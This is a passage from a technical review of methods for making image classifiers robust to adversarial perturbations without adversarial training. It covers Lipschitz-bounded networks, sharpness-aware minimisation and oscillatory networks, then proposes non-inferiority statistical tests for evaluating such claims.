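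The version with the exponential penalty has almost 11 points more clean accuracy than DyART and, under Auto-PGD alone, 16 points more robust accuracy. Under the full set of attacks, it loses almost all of its robustness, while DyART's is nearly unchanged. Large logits are probably masking the gradients, since the loss rewards larger leads for the correct class.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that the exponential penalty and the initial period of standard training improve robustness, but their own AutoAttack results were at or near zero with and without these additions, which doesn't support this conclusion. Their comparison with DyART is more informative. They found that measuring distances more accurately did not help on its own, and they suspect that DyART succeeds because it correctly computes how each distance changes with the weights.

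DyART was the only method in this comparison that provided robustness, and it had the largest drop in clean accuracy, 16.4 points. It also searches for harmful changes to the input during training, so its loss is adversarial. The margin losses that kept clean accuracy above 80% provided essentially no robustness.

### Penalties at random points

Khan and colleagues avoid input gradients altogether. For each training image x they add random noise to get a neighbour x′, and they penalise the network when its internal features g move too far:

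max(0, ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − L² · ‖x − x′‖²)

Here L is the largest amplification they want to allow. On MNIST, their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the models without the penalty collapsed. They tested it with PGD and two other gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking may explain part of the result.

Sampling random neighbours is a weak test of sensitivity. Suppose a network's output changes by 100 per unit of distance in one direction and not at all in the others. With 3,072 inputs, a random direction typically changes the output by only 100/√3,072, or about 1.8 per unit. Fewer than one random sample in a hundred would trigger a penalty with L = 5, but an attacker can find the sensitive direction immediately by following the gradient.

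A heavier penalty or a lower L does not guarantee more robustness. Khan and colleagues point out that the most stable function is a constant one, which is useless for classification. Lowering L also brings the features of different classes closer together, so a smaller change in the features can alter the prediction.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Lipschitz-bounded networks limit sensitivity by construction, for every change to every image. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. When layers are applied in sequence, their combined Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their individual constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

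For an ordinary network, this product is too large to be useful. If each of twenty layers can triple the length of some vector, the product is about 3.5 billion. Lipschitz-bounded networks instead use matrices that are orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the product is 1 when every matrix is orthogonal.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this limit produces a guarantee. If the logits as a group move at most L times as far as the image, the difference between two logits changes at most √2 · L times as fast. No ℓ2 change smaller than

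(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

can therefore alter the prediction. With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 guarantees a distance of 0.141, or 36/255. Computing the guarantee takes one run of the network and no attack.

Limiting a network's sensitivity through its structure fixes the weakness of losses that only reshape the outputs, because a wider lead for the top class then moves the decision boundary farther from the input. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network was guaranteed to keep its prediction within a distance of about 0.24.

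The guarantee depends on a correct value for L. A common method for computing the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the guaranteed distance. Brau and colleagues also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who exposed errors in a widely known certification program. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58 for a model on which attacks succeeded within that distance.

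### How the loss sets the trade-off

Limiting sensitivity does not by itself reduce accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing the outputs of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or its robustness. To show how flexible such networks are, the researchers trained one to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy. For such networks, the loss function determines whether training favours accuracy or robustness.

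For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they use the cross-entropy loss

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x)))

where f(x) is the network's output and τ is a temperature. An ordinary network can make τ irrelevant by enlarging its outputs. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so τ controls which images have the most influence on training.

If one image is classified correctly with an output of 0.2 and another is misclassified by the same amount, the loss with τ = 1 gives them weights of 0.45 and 0.55. Training therefore pushes the correct image farther from the boundary almost as strongly as it corrects the mistake. With τ = 50, the misclassified image has about 22,000 times the influence of the correct one, so training concentrates on mistakes and does little to move correctly classified images farther from the boundary.

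A higher τ therefore favours clean accuracy over robustness. Béthune and colleagues observed this trade-off on CIFAR-10, where a small network with a well-chosen setting reached 88.2% validation accuracy. They also proved that the classifier at the robust extreme, which has the largest average guaranteed distance (counted as negative for mistakes), can misclassify nearly half of all inputs even when the classes do not overlap.

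*LiST* (2026) points out that changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the network's Lipschitz constant, and *LipSSD* (2026) applies the method to object detection in images. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that divides the outputs by the temperature, so with this loss a higher temperature gives longer guaranteed distances and lower clean accuracy. The loss also subtracts a fixed margin from the correct class's logit, which trains the network to make that logit exceed the others by at least the margin. A typical margin is √2 · L · ε, the lead needed for a guarantee at budget ε.

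These losses use only unaltered images and produce robustness that can be proved, so they are the clearest evidence that robustness does not require searching for adversarial examples. But they still trade clean accuracy for robustness, and a single setting controls how much.

### Certified results and their clean accuracy

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz-bounded networks to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. The table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with those of two earlier networks, using certified accuracy under three ℓ2 budgets.

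| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

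Without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and by far the lowest clean accuracy. Adding generated images to the 256-million-weight LipNeXt raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points. As with adversarial training, a shortage of data accounted for part of the lost accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell.

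The best LipNeXt model's clean accuracy is 3.3 points below the 96.00% that Bunzel gives for a standard WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding LipNeXt model has 63.6% clean accuracy, about 17 points below the WideResNet's 80.75%. Neither baseline is matched, since the architectures and training data differ.

These budgets are also much smaller than the usual ones. The smallest, 36/255 (0.141), is just over a quarter of the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spreading a change of ℓ2 length 0.141 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each colour value by only 0.65/255. The certificates therefore guarantee almost nothing at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although the networks may be more robust than the certificates establish.

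Transformers use attention to relate one part of an image to another, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. The method is therefore also unavailable for architectures such as Swin-B, on which the gradient penalty worked best.

On ImageNet, the drop in clean accuracy is much larger. Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-weight network with different settings for two ℓ2 budgets. For a budget of 36/255, it reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. For a budget of 1, about seven times as large, it reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, a drop of 16 points in clean accuracy. Even the more accurate version is almost 19 points below the 75.80% clean accuracy that Salman and colleagues measured for a standard ResNet-50.

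## Robustness from weight perturbation and from network design

Two other methods train without adversarial images and without penalising a model's sensitivity to its input. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, and Oscillatory Predictive Learning combines a pretraining loss with an unusual kind of network. Both have produced higher clean accuracy than the standard baselines they were compared with. SAM's robustness seems real but is limited to very small input perturbations. Oscillatory Predictive Learning has much higher measured robustness, but the attacks used to test it were incomplete and the baseline was weak.

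### Training against changes to the weights

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to make networks more accurate on new data. Its objective is

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of L(f(x; θ + ν), y)]

where f(x; θ + ν) is the network's output after its weights have changed by ν, and ρ limits the size of that change. Adversarial training has the same form, with the change applied to the image instead. SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step, so an update takes about twice as much computation as in standard training. The images stay unaltered, so this is a non-adversarial loss even though it involves a search.

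In their 2024 study of SAM, Zhang and colleagues argue that a network trained to tolerate changes to its weights should also tolerate changes to its input images. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, an attacker who changes the input by δ shifts the output by Wδ, while SAM shifts it by Δx when it changes the weights by Δ. Later layers receive a shifted signal in both cases, so learning to tolerate one shift may help with the other. The analogy is loose because SAM normally applies one weight change to a whole batch of images, while an attacker can choose the worst change for each image.

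They also give a proof for linear classifiers on the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one robust feature and many fragile ones. Let w be the weight on the robust feature when each of the n fragile features has weight 1. Standard training gives

w* = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2η)

where p is the robust feature's accuracy and η is the mean of each fragile feature. Adversarial training with a budget ε below η replaces η with η − ε. With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, it triples the weight on the robust feature. SAM also increases the weight, by a fraction that Zhang and colleagues estimate as ⅔ρ².

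That estimate is much too large, because a factor of exp(−w²/2n) becomes exp(−w²) partway through the proof. With the correct factor, the fractional increase is about ρ²/(3n). For n = 10,000 and ρ = 1, SAM raises the weight by roughly 0.003%, not 67%. SAM favours the robust feature in this model, but by too little to explain the robustness measured on real images.

The model's prediction about clean accuracy is also wrong. In the model, the weight w* already maximises clean accuracy, so SAM's larger weight must lower it slightly, but SAM raised clean accuracy in most of the experiments. This is probably because the proof assumes the data distribution is fully known, whereas real networks learn from a limited sample, and SAM was designed to help them generalise from it.

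### Whether flat solutions are robust ones

Another possible explanation is that SAM finds flat solutions, as it is meant to, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. However, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with SAM or other forms of regularisation often end up in sharper minima, and that these can coincide with better generalisation and robustness. If so, flatness can't be the whole reason SAM helps.

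A recent attempt to derive a robustness guarantee from flatness also failed. Walter and colleagues (2026) used the flatness of a network's last layer to calculate how far an input could move before its loss rose by a given amount. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, traced the failure to the assumption that every example's gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, when only their average has to be zero.

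Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, which leaves a non-zero gradient at every example. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by more than 210 times the supposed maximum.

In five trained ResNets, Opazo moved the last-layer features of 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images in the most harmful direction by up to 0.3% of their length. In every case, the loss again rose by more than the flatness term predicted. The missing term is the slope of the loss with respect to the features, which is closely related to the input gradient. Opazo did not test SAM, so these results weaken one explanation for SAM's robustness but don't cast doubt on the measurements of it.

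### How much robustness SAM provides

Zhang and colleagues measured SAM's rise in robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100 with a version of ResNet-18. The 3.4% baseline used Adam, a common optimiser. They also trained a network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and this network is a better baseline because it was more accurate and much more robust than the Adam one. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255.

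| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Standard, SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM with ρ = 0.4 improves on SGD by 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 14 points in robust accuracy. The robust gain is still substantial, though smaller than the 22-point gain over Adam.

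Adversarial training also compares better when the size of its training perturbations suits the test. The model with 64.2% clean accuracy was trained against image perturbations four times as large as those in the test. Training at 16/255 instead made the model slightly more robust and raised its clean accuracy by ten points. That model's clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower than that of SAM with ρ = 0.4, but its robust accuracy is more than twice as high.

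SAM's robustness drops quickly as the attack gets stronger. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper by Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), tests this on CIFAR-100. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, robust accuracy was 28.3% with SAM and 13.6% with standard training. At 2/255, it fell to 6.5% and 1.7%, while the adversarially trained models had between 31.4% and 52.0%. At the usual budget of 8/255, SAM would probably have almost no robustness left.

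Results on other architectures are less impressive. The next table covers three networks on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 1/255, but the ResNet-18 figures for standard training and SAM match their results for an ℓ2 budget of 32/255.

| Network | Standard, clean | SAM, clean | Standard, robust | SAM, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
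| ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 95.4% | 31.7% | 43.6% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| WideResNet | 95.2% | 95.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 87.2% | 79.7% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 69.2% | 69.4% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 62.2% | 51.9% |

SAM improved clean and robust accuracy on all three networks, but the gain in robust accuracy was 11.9 points on ResNet-18 and less than three on the others. The transformer's 69.2% clean accuracy is very low for CIFAR-10, so that comparison is less informative. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised clean accuracy from 57.4% to 57.9% and robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 gave 41.6% clean accuracy and 32.8% robust accuracy.

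Zhang and colleagues found gains outside image classification too. A language model for judging film reviews kept its accuracy of about 84.5% with SAM, while one word-substitution attack's success rate fell from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%. In a task that involves labeling every pixel of a photograph, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 66.9% to 68.6% on ordinary images and from 37.7% to 40.4% under PGD at 1/255.

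### What the SAM results support

These results support Claim C, which requires only some robustness to small changes with no drop in clean accuracy. SAM adds nothing to the network that would obviously interfere with gradient-based attacks, and AutoAttack also includes an attack that needs no gradients. The improvement appears on several datasets and architectures, but its size depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD raised robust accuracy from 13.9% to 31.7%, and switching from SGD to SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised it to 51.8%, a similar gain. Robustness to such small changes is evidently sensitive to ordinary training choices.

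Claim A fails, because SAM's robust accuracy is already below 10% at ℓ∞ 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. SAM also trades clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 48.1% to 58.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 94.5%, the same as the SGD baseline. A larger ρ might well lower clean accuracy below that baseline.

Claim B is harder to judge because even the smallest budgets that Zhang and colleagues tried in adversarial training gave far more robustness than SAM. A rough comparison is to use the standard SGD network for a random 60% of images and the adversarially trained network with 74.3% clean accuracy for the rest. This would give about 30% robust accuracy and 75.6% clean accuracy. SAM with ρ = 0.5 has about the same robustness and 2.2 points more clean accuracy.

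That is some evidence for B at low levels of robustness. But SAM improves generalisation on its own, and weight perturbation can also be added to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, this raised clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3%. A fair test would compare SAM alone with weight perturbation plus adversarial training at a very small budget, and SAM might have no advantage.

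All three authors of the workshop paper also worked on the 2024 study, so the two papers are not independent replications of each other.

### A network of oscillating units

Oscillatory Predictive Learning relies on a network design that Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. Each unit is an arrow of fixed length that rotates, and connected units pull one another into or out of alignment. In two dimensions, an arrow's direction is a single angle θᵢ, and the pull follows the Kuramoto model of synchronisation from physics:

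rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the unit's own rotation speed, and the sum runs over the units connected to it. A positive Jᵢⱼ turns the two arrows towards the same direction, and a negative one turns them towards opposite directions. The image also pulls on each arrow. After a few updates, the network computes its features from the arrows' relative directions.

Habibi and colleagues suggest that this design resists attacks because neighbouring units can correct a disturbed unit. They add a pretraining stage without labels, in which the network learns to predict its features for one cropped or recoloured version of an image from its features for another. A second loss term keeps the predictions close to the features of the original image. The network then trains on labelled images with cross-entropy, and neither stage searches for adversarial perturbations.

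The resulting model has 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, averaged over five training runs. This robust accuracy is higher than the adversarially trained MeanSparse model's 75.28%, but that model has 93.6% clean accuracy and was tested against a different set of attacks. On CIFAR-100, the resulting model's robust accuracy is 50.44%. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, less than 1/300 of the computation used for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

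### Whether the loss or the network is responsible

Habibi and colleagues separated the effects of the network and the pretraining on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with the pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillating network | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillating network with the pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| The same with four-dimensional arrows | 92.06% | 0.03% |

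The pretraining loss did not improve ResNet-50's robustness. Any robustness the full method has therefore depends on the oscillating network, and the result is not evidence that a new loss can make ordinary networks robust. Even on the oscillating network, the choice of loss seems to matter little. In a separate comparison, the older pretraining method SimSiam reached 74.80% robust accuracy, and the chosen method reached 76.56%.

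The clean accuracy of 86.81% is 4.6 points above the ResNet-50 baseline only because that baseline is so weak. Miyato and colleagues provide better baselines in their CIFAR-10 experiments, including a matched network with the same layer sizes and training settings as the first oscillating network in the table but no oscillating units.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.41% | 0.00% |
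| Matched network without oscillation | 93.46% | 0.00% |
| Oscillating network, two-dimensional arrows | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| Oscillating network with attention, two-dimensional arrows | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| Oscillating network with attention, four-dimensional arrows | 93.51% | 0.00% |

Oscillatory Predictive Learning is 6.7 points less accurate on clean images than the matched network and 7.6 points less accurate than ResNet-18. The training recipes differ, but both gaps are close to the 7.9-point average loss from adversarial training in Bunzel's exact matches. The method is 5.3 points less accurate than even its own four-dimensional variant. It therefore doesn't support Claim A, whatever its true robustness.

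If the robustness of Oscillatory Predictive Learning were real, Claim B would be within reach. Using the same 50,000 images, it would beat both the 84.62% clean accuracy and the 55.27% robust accuracy of the WideResNet-34-10 that Huang and colleagues list as trained without generated images. The comparison therefore depends on the quality of the attack used to measure robustness.

### A transferred attack that beats the direct one

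The arrows start in random directions, so the network's output varies from run to run. AutoAttack has a version for such models that averages gradients over many runs. It includes only two attacks, both gradient-based, and omits FAB and Square Attack. Habibi and colleagues ran Square Attack separately, along with PGD and a transfer attack that used adversarial perturbations generated on a ResNet-50.

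| Attack | Accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% | 82.32% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% | 82.11% |
| AutoAttack, version for random models | 76.63% | not given |
| Square Attack | 81.81% | not given |
| Transferred from ResNet-50 | 70.59% | 78.52% |

Some of these results are reassuring. More PGD steps lowered accuracy, and Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks.

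The transferred attack, however, did better than the direct attacks under both budgets even though it used no information about the defended network, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. It also shows that the true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. If an image counted as robust only when it survived both AutoAttack and the transferred attack, the figure would be between about 60% and 71%, depending on how much the two sets of fooled images overlap. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result further.

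Pretraining raised the oscillating network's robust accuracy by 11.7 points under direct AutoAttack, but by only 3.5 points under the transferred attack, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.8 points, which may account for part of the smaller gain. Without pretraining, the direct attack was still the stronger of the two. Much of the 11.7-point gain may therefore come from pretraining making the network harder to attack with gradients, without making it much more robust.

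### Sudden changes in robustness

Small changes to the network can eliminate nearly all of its measured robustness. Moving from two-dimensional to four-dimensional arrows lowered robust accuracy from 76.63% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional arrows are bound tightly to their neighbours, while four-dimensional ones have enough freedom to respond to an attack. Miyato and colleagues found a similar drop when they removed the step that discards the part of each pull pointing along the arrow. Without this step, the arrows keep their fixed length and only the distance they rotate in each update changes, but robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%.

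This pattern could come from a real trade-off, if the two-dimensional design forces the network to ignore fragile features, or from gradient masking. Miyato and colleagues observed that two-dimensional arrows fluctuate noisily from one update to the next, and gradients backpropagated through these fluctuations may guide an attack poorly. In that case, the four-dimensional network would be easier to attack but no more fragile. Accuracy under the transferred attack doesn't show which explanation is right, because perturbations designed for a ResNet-50 may work poorly on a very different network.

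Results may also vary more between training runs than the standard deviation of 0.76 points across the five main runs suggests. Habibi and colleagues list two runs with identical settings in a table of further experiments. One has 87.91% clean and 75.85% robust accuracy, and the other has 89.61% and 30.13%. Either the runs differed in a setting the table doesn't list, or the same settings can give very different results.

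Two further tests would be informative and fairly easy to run. Habibi and colleagues trained a version with fixed starting directions, which had 85.25% clean and 76.81% robust accuracy, so the high score doesn't depend on randomness. Researchers could run the full AutoAttack on this version. They could also find harmful changes using the four-dimensional network, which is easy to attack and has almost the same design, and then try those changes on the two-dimensional one. A similar transfer did the most damage to Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

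No other group appears to have published a re-test of Oscillatory Predictive Learning by early December 2026. Habibi and colleagues report 64.98% for the oscillating network alone, close to the 64.9% from Miyato and colleagues. However, both figures come from AutoAttack with averaged gradients, so any weakness in that attack would affect both.

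## What a test across several architectures would have to show

Experiments on non-adversarial losses have usually lacked a matched baseline, a range of training strengths or a strong attack, and many cover only one or two architectures. A better test would train each architecture three ways: with standard training, with adversarial training and with the new loss. It would set the criteria for success before anyone sees the results.

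### Turning the claims into tests

For CIFAR-10, the natural budget is the usual ℓ∞ 8/255. With a margin of 0.5 points for clean accuracy and a minimum robust accuracy of 40%, the three claims become:

- Claim A, substantial robustness at no cost: on every architecture, the clean-accuracy cost is below 0.5 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 is above 40%.
- Claim B, a lower cost than adversarial training: at equal robust accuracy, the new loss gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training does, throughout a range chosen beforehand, such as 20% to 50%.
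- Claim C, some robustness at no cost: the clean-accuracy cost is below 0.5 points, and robust accuracy at 1/255 is at least 10 points higher than with standard training.

Each condition must hold for every value in the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of experiments.

The 40% minimum is not demanding, since it is slightly below the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers need to set it in advance because they could otherwise lower it to whatever their loss achieves. If slow attacks limit them to testing 1,000 images, the confidence interval extends about three points either way, so a loss needs a measured robust accuracy of about 43% to clear the minimum.

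For Claim C, the standard network should use whichever common optimiser gives the better baseline. In the SAM experiments, the choice of optimiser mattered almost as much as using SAM.

### Equal data and equal tuning

All three methods should use the same training images, including any generated ones, and the same pre-trained starting point if there is one. Researchers should train the standard networks themselves, because published accuracies like those Bunzel used can vary by a point or two with the training recipe, enough to hide a 0.5-point margin.

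Standard and adversarial training work best with different amounts of data augmentation, so using the same settings for both would put one at a disadvantage. It is fairer to tune every method over the same set of possible settings, with the same number of trials. If the new loss needs twice the computation per update, those settings should include the option of training the standard network for twice as long.

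The number of trials matters because the best of many results is partly luck. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that the expected best result rises with the number of experiments. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of 10 runs will be about 0.23 points above average and the best of 100 about 0.38. A researcher who tried the new loss 100 times and the baseline once could get an advantage equal to most of the 0.5-point margin by luck alone.

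These gains don't carry over to new images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Researchers should therefore choose settings using images held out from the training set and use the test images once, at the end.

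Researchers also need a strong attack when tuning for robustness. With a weak one, they may select the settings that best mask gradients. For example, Brooks and colleagues' margin loss looked robust under one of AutoAttack's four attacks but not under the full set.

### Comparing frontiers

Every method that trades clean accuracy for robustness has a setting that controls the trade-off, such as the perturbation budget in adversarial training or the weight of a gradient penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised their penalty's weight, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. If a test compares methods at only one setting each, its result therefore depends mainly on which settings the researchers chose.

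*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends varying each method's setting and comparing the resulting frontiers. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Suppose adversarial training gives 91% clean and 38% robust accuracy with a training budget of 4/255, and 87% clean and 48% robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255. The new loss gives 89.5% clean and 41% robust accuracy. All robust accuracies are for attacks at 8/255. The model trained with the new loss has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than the model adversarially trained at 8/255, but 7 points less robust accuracy. None of the three models beats another on both measures.

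A simple mixture of the two adversarially trained models does better, however. If a system uses the first model on a random 70% of images and the second on the rest, it has

clean accuracy = 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 87 = 89.8%

robust accuracy ≥ 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 48 = 41%

The robust accuracy is a minimum because an attacker who doesn't know which model will classify the image may succeed less often. Adversarial training can therefore match the new loss's robustness with 0.3 points more clean accuracy. To support Claim B on a plot of clean and robust accuracy, a new loss's result must lie above the straight line between the results of any two adversarially trained models, not just above the individual results.

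The sweep should start with very small perturbation budgets for training. Adversarial training at 0.5/255 lowers clean accuracy only slightly, and without such models a weakly robust new loss has no suitable baseline. Shafahi and colleagues reported 5,418 minutes for one seven-step run. At that rate, ten runs at each of five budgets would take 188 days on the same hardware. Researchers could instead run each setting two or three times to find the frontier, then train ten new networks at the settings on which the claims depend.

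### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no cost"

A conventional significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two methods are equally accurate. If they don't, the methods may be equal or the experiment may have been too small. Suppose a new loss truly lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point, and researchers compare it with the standard model on 1,000 images. If the two models disagree on 40 of those images, the test would miss the difference about two times in three.

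Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. They use non-inferiority tests, which reverse the starting assumption. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), written by the US drug regulator, starts from the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least a margin M. Researchers reject this hypothesis only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below M. For clean accuracy, the hypothesis to reject is

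clean-accuracy cost ≥ 0.5 points

A small or noisy experiment has a wide interval and fails this test, whereas it would easily produce "no significant difference".

Some machine-learning researchers already use the method. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends it for a new model with an advantage that accuracy does not measure, such as lower cost. Robustness is another such advantage.

The margin should be the largest drop in clean accuracy that would not matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points, partly because a test on 2,000 items can't resolve much smaller differences. That margin would be too wide here, because Salman and colleagues' Wide ResNet-50-2 lost only 1.2 points when they trained it adversarially at 0.5/255, so even adversarial training could pass the test.

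*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) instead set a margin about equal to the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, that would be roughly 0.15 points, which would take many runs to test. A margin of 0.5 points is much smaller than the amount by which adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but large enough to test with a practical number of runs.

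Researchers must choose the margin before they see the results, because afterward they could make any experiment pass by setting the margin slightly above the top of its interval. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses the biases that can result from choosing the margin later.

A loss can pass the test and still measurably reduce clean accuracy. If the interval for the reduction runs from 0.16 to 0.44 points, the reduction is below the half-point margin but almost certainly above zero. No experiment can show that the reduction is exactly zero, so passing the test shows only that it is smaller than the margin.

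### Using adversarial training as a check

Poor experimental work makes a real difference harder to find, so it makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns of this, and calls the ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity". It describes the scientifically ideal trial as one with three groups, which receive the new treatment, an established treatment and a placebo. If the established treatment does not beat the placebo by about the usual amount, something is wrong with the trial.

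Adversarial training can provide the same check for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it should lower clean accuracy by several points compared with standard training. If it doesn't, the standard network may be badly trained or the task too easy for a drop to appear. MNIST would fail this check at moderate perturbation sizes.

The standard network also needs an accuracy close to the best published result for its architecture, unlike the weak baselines in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

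### A worked example with 10,000 images

Suppose researchers test a standard model and a model trained with the new loss on the same 10,000 images. Images that both classify correctly, or that both misclassify, don't affect the difference in accuracy. Only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of images that only the standard model gets right and c the number that only the new model gets right. With n images in total,

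clean-accuracy cost = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If the models disagree on 400 images, the standard error is about √400 / 10,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.39 points, either way.

| Only standard right | Only new loss right | Measured cost | 95% interval | Significant difference | Cost below 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
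| 200 | 200 | 0.0 | −0.39 to 0.39 | No | Yes |
| 205 | 195 | 0.1 | −0.29 to 0.49 | No | Yes |
| 215 | 185 | 0.3 | −0.09 to 0.69 | No | Not shown |
| 225 | 175 | 0.5 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Yes | Not shown |
| 260 | 140 | 1.2 | 0.81 to 1.59 | Yes | No |

For the third row, a paper could report "no significant difference" even though the data are compatible with a drop of 0.69 points in clean accuracy. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, treats each disagreement as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 215 to 185 would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result neither establishes a difference nor rules one out.

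Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. If researchers instead tested two models with 95% accuracy on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.31 points. The interval would extend 0.6 points either way, so even two models with equal measured accuracy would fail the test.

Even with the same images, one pair of models per architecture is not enough. If the new loss does not reduce clean accuracy, the measured drop will be small enough to pass about 70% of the time. Claim A requires a pass on every architecture, so with five architectures such a loss would pass only about 17% of the time, and the failures would be due to lack of data.

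### Variation between training runs

The interval in the worked example applies only to the two networks trained there. A claim about a loss function concerns all the networks it might produce, which differ because starting weights, image order and augmentation are random.

Jordan measured the variation between full-length training runs of a nine-layer ResNet with an average clean accuracy of 94.42%. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole population of similar images varied by only 0.033 points, so most of the observed variation came from chance in which test images each network got right.

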